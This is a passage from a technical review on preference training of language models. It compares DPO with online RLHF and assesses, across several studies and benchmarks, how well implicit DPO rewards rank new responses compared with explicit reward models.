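Song and colleagues give the clearest theoretical argument against relying on a fixed dataset. They prove that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the optimal policy only under global coverage, which requires an upper bound on π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that holds for every policy training might produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−1000 or less. If training could produce a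 policy that always gives that response, the bound would have to be at least 10^1000.

RLHF needs the limit only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference, because it computes its penalty on the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards for a prompt span a range of R, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most R/β, since a larger penalty would outweigh any gain in reward over the reference. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty.

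A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference and still assign some responses a much higher probability than the reference does. With a divergence of 1, it could give 10% of its probability to a response that is roughly 20,000 times rarer under the reference. The guarantee for RLHF is therefore useful only if the nearby policies have no such large ratios.

Song and colleagues' algorithm, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the existing comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from new responses sampled from the policy. It outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Reddit summaries, where it had a higher GPT-4 win rate and a lower KL divergence. HyPO uses no reward model and no new labels, so its advantage suggests that part of the benefit of online training comes from applying the KL penalty to the policy's own responses.

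In the online method that Swamy and colleagues tested, an explicit reward model instead chose the best and worst of the fresh samples. If only A and B had been compared, HyPO's penalty would keep C near 0.22, while a reward model that scored C correctly could raise it towards 0.529. A reward model that overrated C would raise it too far, so how well this labelling works depends on how accurately the model scores responses it was not trained on.

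## How well a policy's implied reward ranks new responses

A DPO policy can also label new responses, because its log ratio to the reference gives every response a score. This score could replace a separate reward model if it ranks responses outside the training data about as accurately. The identity between rewards and policies cannot show whether it does, because every policy is optimal for its own log ratio, even if that log ratio ranks responses badly.

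*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit rewards that start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how the network computes the reward. The explicit reward is the dot product of a trained vector, called the linear head, and h(x, y), the network's hidden representation of the prompt x and the complete response y. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model.

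The measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. In the main experiments, both types ranked more than 99% of the training comparisons correctly, so differences on new responses come from how well each type generalises.

### How one update affects other responses

Razin and colleagues ask how a training step on one comparison changes the reward of another response. To simplify the calculation, they hold the hidden representations fixed. Training then changes only the linear head in the explicit model, and only the matrix that turns representations into token scores in the implicit one.

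For the explicit reward, the change for a new prompt x′ and response y′ is

η w h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)),

where η is the learning rate and w is the probability that the current reward gives to the wrong choice. The new response gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Its tokens matter only through this representation, which in a pretrained model largely reflects meaning.

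The implicit reward depends directly on the tokens. Suppose a model answers a question with one word, and labellers prefer "yes" to "no". Training raises the score of "yes" by 1, lowers that of "no" by 1, and leaves the scores of "certainly" and "nope" unchanged. For the explicit reward, suppose one coordinate of the representation measures agreement and the linear head gives it a weight of 1. With β = 1 and illustrative values, the rewards are as follows.

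| Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.697 | 0.555 | 1 |
| certainly | 0.3 | 0.192 | −0.445 | 0.9 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.047 | −1.445 | −1 |
| nope | 0.1 | 0.064 | −0.445 | −0.8 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes", but it loses probability when "yes" gains it, because both words are options for the same position. It ends up with the same implicit reward as "nope".

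For longer responses, the change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the training token comes from the preferred response, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens match and can be negative if they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. A training step that raises the reward of a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

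### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a sharp version of this result under strong assumptions. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is one token long, both types of reward can fit the training comparisons, and the learning rate is small enough. Both types then fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on comparisons between tokens that never appeared in training, because such tokens always tie, as "certainly" and "nope" do in the table.

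The explicit reward can rank new responses more accurately than the implied reward. One direction in representation space separates the preferred training responses from the rejected ones with the widest margin. After enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. It has no guaranteed advantage if the representations do not group responses by meaning.

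The theorem assumes fixed representations, but ordinary training also changes how the network represents the prompt, which changes the scores of unseen tokens. In the one-word tests of *Unintentional Unalignment*, this sometimes favoured variants of the preferred word and sometimes words with the opposite meaning. The theorem therefore identifies a weakness of implicit rewards but does not predict their accuracy in practice.

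### Paraphrased answers

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained all the parameters of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer agreement on 80 prompts. They then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

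| Answers | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 means the implicit rewards put nearly every paraphrased pair in the wrong order, which is much worse than guessing. The wording probably contributed. Two of the four disagreeing answers in training begin with "My" and none of the agreeing ones do, so training makes "My" a less likely first word, but both paraphrased agreeing answers begin with it. The test shows that an implicit reward can depend on wording instead of meaning, though a reversal this complete may not be typical.

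### Changes of wording and changes of subject

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. Each test set had 200 comparisons.

For the chat models, the token-level shift was test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The domain shift was mathematics and code, partly from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). For the mathematics models, the token-level shift was RewardBench's mathematics questions, and the domain shift was chat and code. The margin in the table is the average gap between the two rewards in a comparison, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards.

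| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 1.667 | 1.035 |
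| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.755 | 0.604 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording. In the chat experiment, explicit rewards were more accurate after such changes, but their accuracy did not fall by less. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both types by about 7 points, while translation into French lowered it by 11 points for explicit rewards and only 3 for implicit ones. Most of the gap between the two types was already present on ordinary test answers. Razin and colleagues explain this by saying that new answers from the same dataset also express familiar kinds of content in different words.

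Implicit rewards' advantage under domain shift is almost as large as their disadvantage on ordinary chat. Six models and three random seeds gave 18 pairs of reward models to compare. After chat training, the implicit reward was more accurate in 14 of the 18 pairs on RewardBench's mathematics questions. On code, it was more accurate in 13 and within one point in the other five. Results on individual test sets show how much the training data affects which reward model is more accurate.

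| Test set | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Mathematics training: explicit | Mathematics training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

Implicit rewards did better on code after both kinds of training. Lambert and colleagues report that many of the code comparisons differ in only one or two tokens. Sensitivity to individual tokens may therefore help on code, though Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. The near-tie under domain shift after mathematics training is less informative, because both types of reward model scored slightly below 50% on every version of the chat test.

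The mathematics results need some caution because RewardBench pairs reference solutions with incorrect answers written by a model, and Lambert and colleagues warn that this format may contain spurious clues. An explicit reward that scores 98.8% may have learned to recognise a style of solution, and the implicit reward's 73.7% after chat training could have a similar cause.

The pattern remained when Razin and colleagues averaged the explicit reward's representations over all the tokens of a response, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, so these two differences between the reward types do not explain it. They also tested a reward model whose reward is the probability of "Yes" when it is asked whether a response is correct. After chat training, its accuracies in the three kinds of test were 0.714, 0.666 and 0.616, close to those of the linear head. Like the implicit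 reward, this reward is computed from token probabilities, but it always uses the same token, "Yes", so the wording of the response affects it only through the hidden representation.

### Hamiltonian cycles

Another possible explanation is that a policy has to learn to write good responses in order to score them well, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that good ranking does not require good writing. A policy's implicit reward can place every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even though

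π(correct | x) ≤ exp(δ/β) × π_ref(correct | x).

A policy can rank responses correctly and still rarely generate a correct one. An example is the optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct responses and 0 for the rest. If β = 1, δ = 2 and the reference policy is correct once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy is correct at most 7.4 times in a billion, yet its log ratios rank every correct response above every incorrect one.

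The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training finds one. They gave Pythia-1B descriptions of networks with ten points and trained it to prefer Hamiltonian cycles to other orderings of the points. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward 0.980. When the implicit model was asked to write a Hamiltonian cycle for each training and test network, it produced no correct cycles.

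This is evidence against the hypothesis that implicit rewards rank badly because the model must also learn to generate responses. Swamy and colleagues used the difficulty of generation to explain differences between trained policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that this explanation may be right. The task may also suit implicit rewards unusually well, since one can check a cycle token by token, looking up whether each point is connected to the one before it.

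### Evidence from 2024

Lin, Seto and colleagues compared implicit and explicit rewards trained on the same data in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on three preference datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on new comparisons from the training dataset was 76.7% for implicit rewards and 76.6% for explicit ones. On five other preference datasets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%. Across all their tests under distribution shift, implicit rewards were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

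The implicit reward sometimes did better than the explicit one. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% on RewardBench and the explicit reward 56.3%. The explicit reward scored higher when they trained on either of the other two datasets.

The two studies disagree about ordinary test data. Lin and colleagues found no average gap, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of 11 points on chat. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, where the gap was between 0 and 3 points, while Razin and colleagues used 2,000. Lin and colleagues also chose the learning rate and number of passes through the data separately for each type of reward. The studies also tested different kinds of shift. Lin and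 colleagues' other datasets still consisted mostly of chat and summaries, so their results do not contradict the advantage of implicit rewards when models are trained on chat and tested on mathematics or code.

RewardBench compared more than 80 public models. DPO models did well on its chat questions but poorly on test sets from older preference datasets, where the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO model scored 52.8% and several leading explicit reward models scored about 75%. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward type, because the models had different training data and some of the explicit ones were trained on the training splits of those older datasets.

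RewardBench is more useful for testing the role of the reference policy. Scoring responses by log π alone lowered the average accuracy of 14 DPO models by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but wrong reference brought accuracy close to guessing, as the formula for the implicit reward predicts.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a result in the opposite direction. The benchmark uses one strong model to write most of the good and bad responses, adds subtle errors, and varies length and formatting. The paper compares public Tülu 2.5 models of both types trained on the same preference datasets.

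| Training data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) | log π alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward did better in every comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model explains this, because accuracy falls without it. But that drop shows only that an implicit reward needs its reference model, not why the full log ratio beats a classifier. The benchmark includes mathematics, code and safety questions, so the results may be another case of implicit rewards staying accurate when the subject changes.

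### Newer benchmarks

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward follows what the user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt for which it is the best of the four. A reward that ignored the prompt would therefore rank 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four chosen (%) |
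|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 55.38 | 31.07 |

The DPO model is only slightly better than a reward that ignores the prompt. The two models share a backbone, but Zhou and Li used them as released, without matching their training data. They tested only one other DPO model, Zephyr-7B, which did slightly worse. Their evidence is therefore suggestive, but their comparison is much less controlled than that of Razin and colleagues.

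Explicit rewards also depend on wording. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the predicted probability of the correct choice falls when the wording or format changes. On chat, the fall was statistically significant in 17 of 21 explicit models with a linear head when words were replaced with synonyms, and in 18 when the text was translated. Of the two DPO models, one had a significant fall under both changes and the other under neither. These results show that a linear head does not guarantee robustness, but they cannot show that implicit rewards are more robust, because only two DPO models were tested and the data were unmatched.

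### Ranking accuracy and the trained policy

Ranking accuracy measures how well a policy's implied reward orders responses that someone else has chosen, so it can be high even when the policy itself writes poor responses. In an extreme case, the Hamiltonian models ranked cycles almost perfectly but could not write one.

A reward model can also rank most test pairs correctly and still have an error that optimisation would amplify. Suppose the reference policy in the running example also gives a nonsense response one time in a thousand, and a reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives the nonsense response a reward of 10. If test pairs come from the reference policy, the reward model correctly ranks 99.7% of pairs of different responses. But at β = 1, the optimal policy for this reward gives the nonsense response 89% of the time.

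Accuracy depends only on the order of rewards, but the margins between them also matter, because reinforcement learning progresses slowly when sampled responses have nearly equal rewards. Razin and colleagues therefore count the larger margins of explicit rewards as a separate advantage. Explicit rewards had larger margins even under domain shift, where implicit rewards were often more accurate.

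Empirical links between accuracy and policy quality are moderate. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of four of the public Tülu 2.5 reward models with the mathematics, code and safety results of the policies that the models' developers had trained against them with PPO. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and neither was statistically significant. Zang and colleagues found a much stronger rank correlation, −0.88, between a reward model's sensitivity to changes in wording and how well its policy withstood training with such changes. But they selected five robust and five fragile reward models, which tends to inflate a correlation, and compared each policy only with its own counterpart trained on clean data.

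Lin and colleagues tested most directly how the choice of reward affects a policy. They began with a Gemma-2B model trained by DPO, which had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. In each of two further rounds, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers used a reward to choose the best and worst as a new training pair. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The explicit reward, which ranked unfamiliar responses better, therefore also produced the better policy. However, the researchers tested only one small model, and they used general instructions rather than the mathematics or code where implicit rewards have done well.
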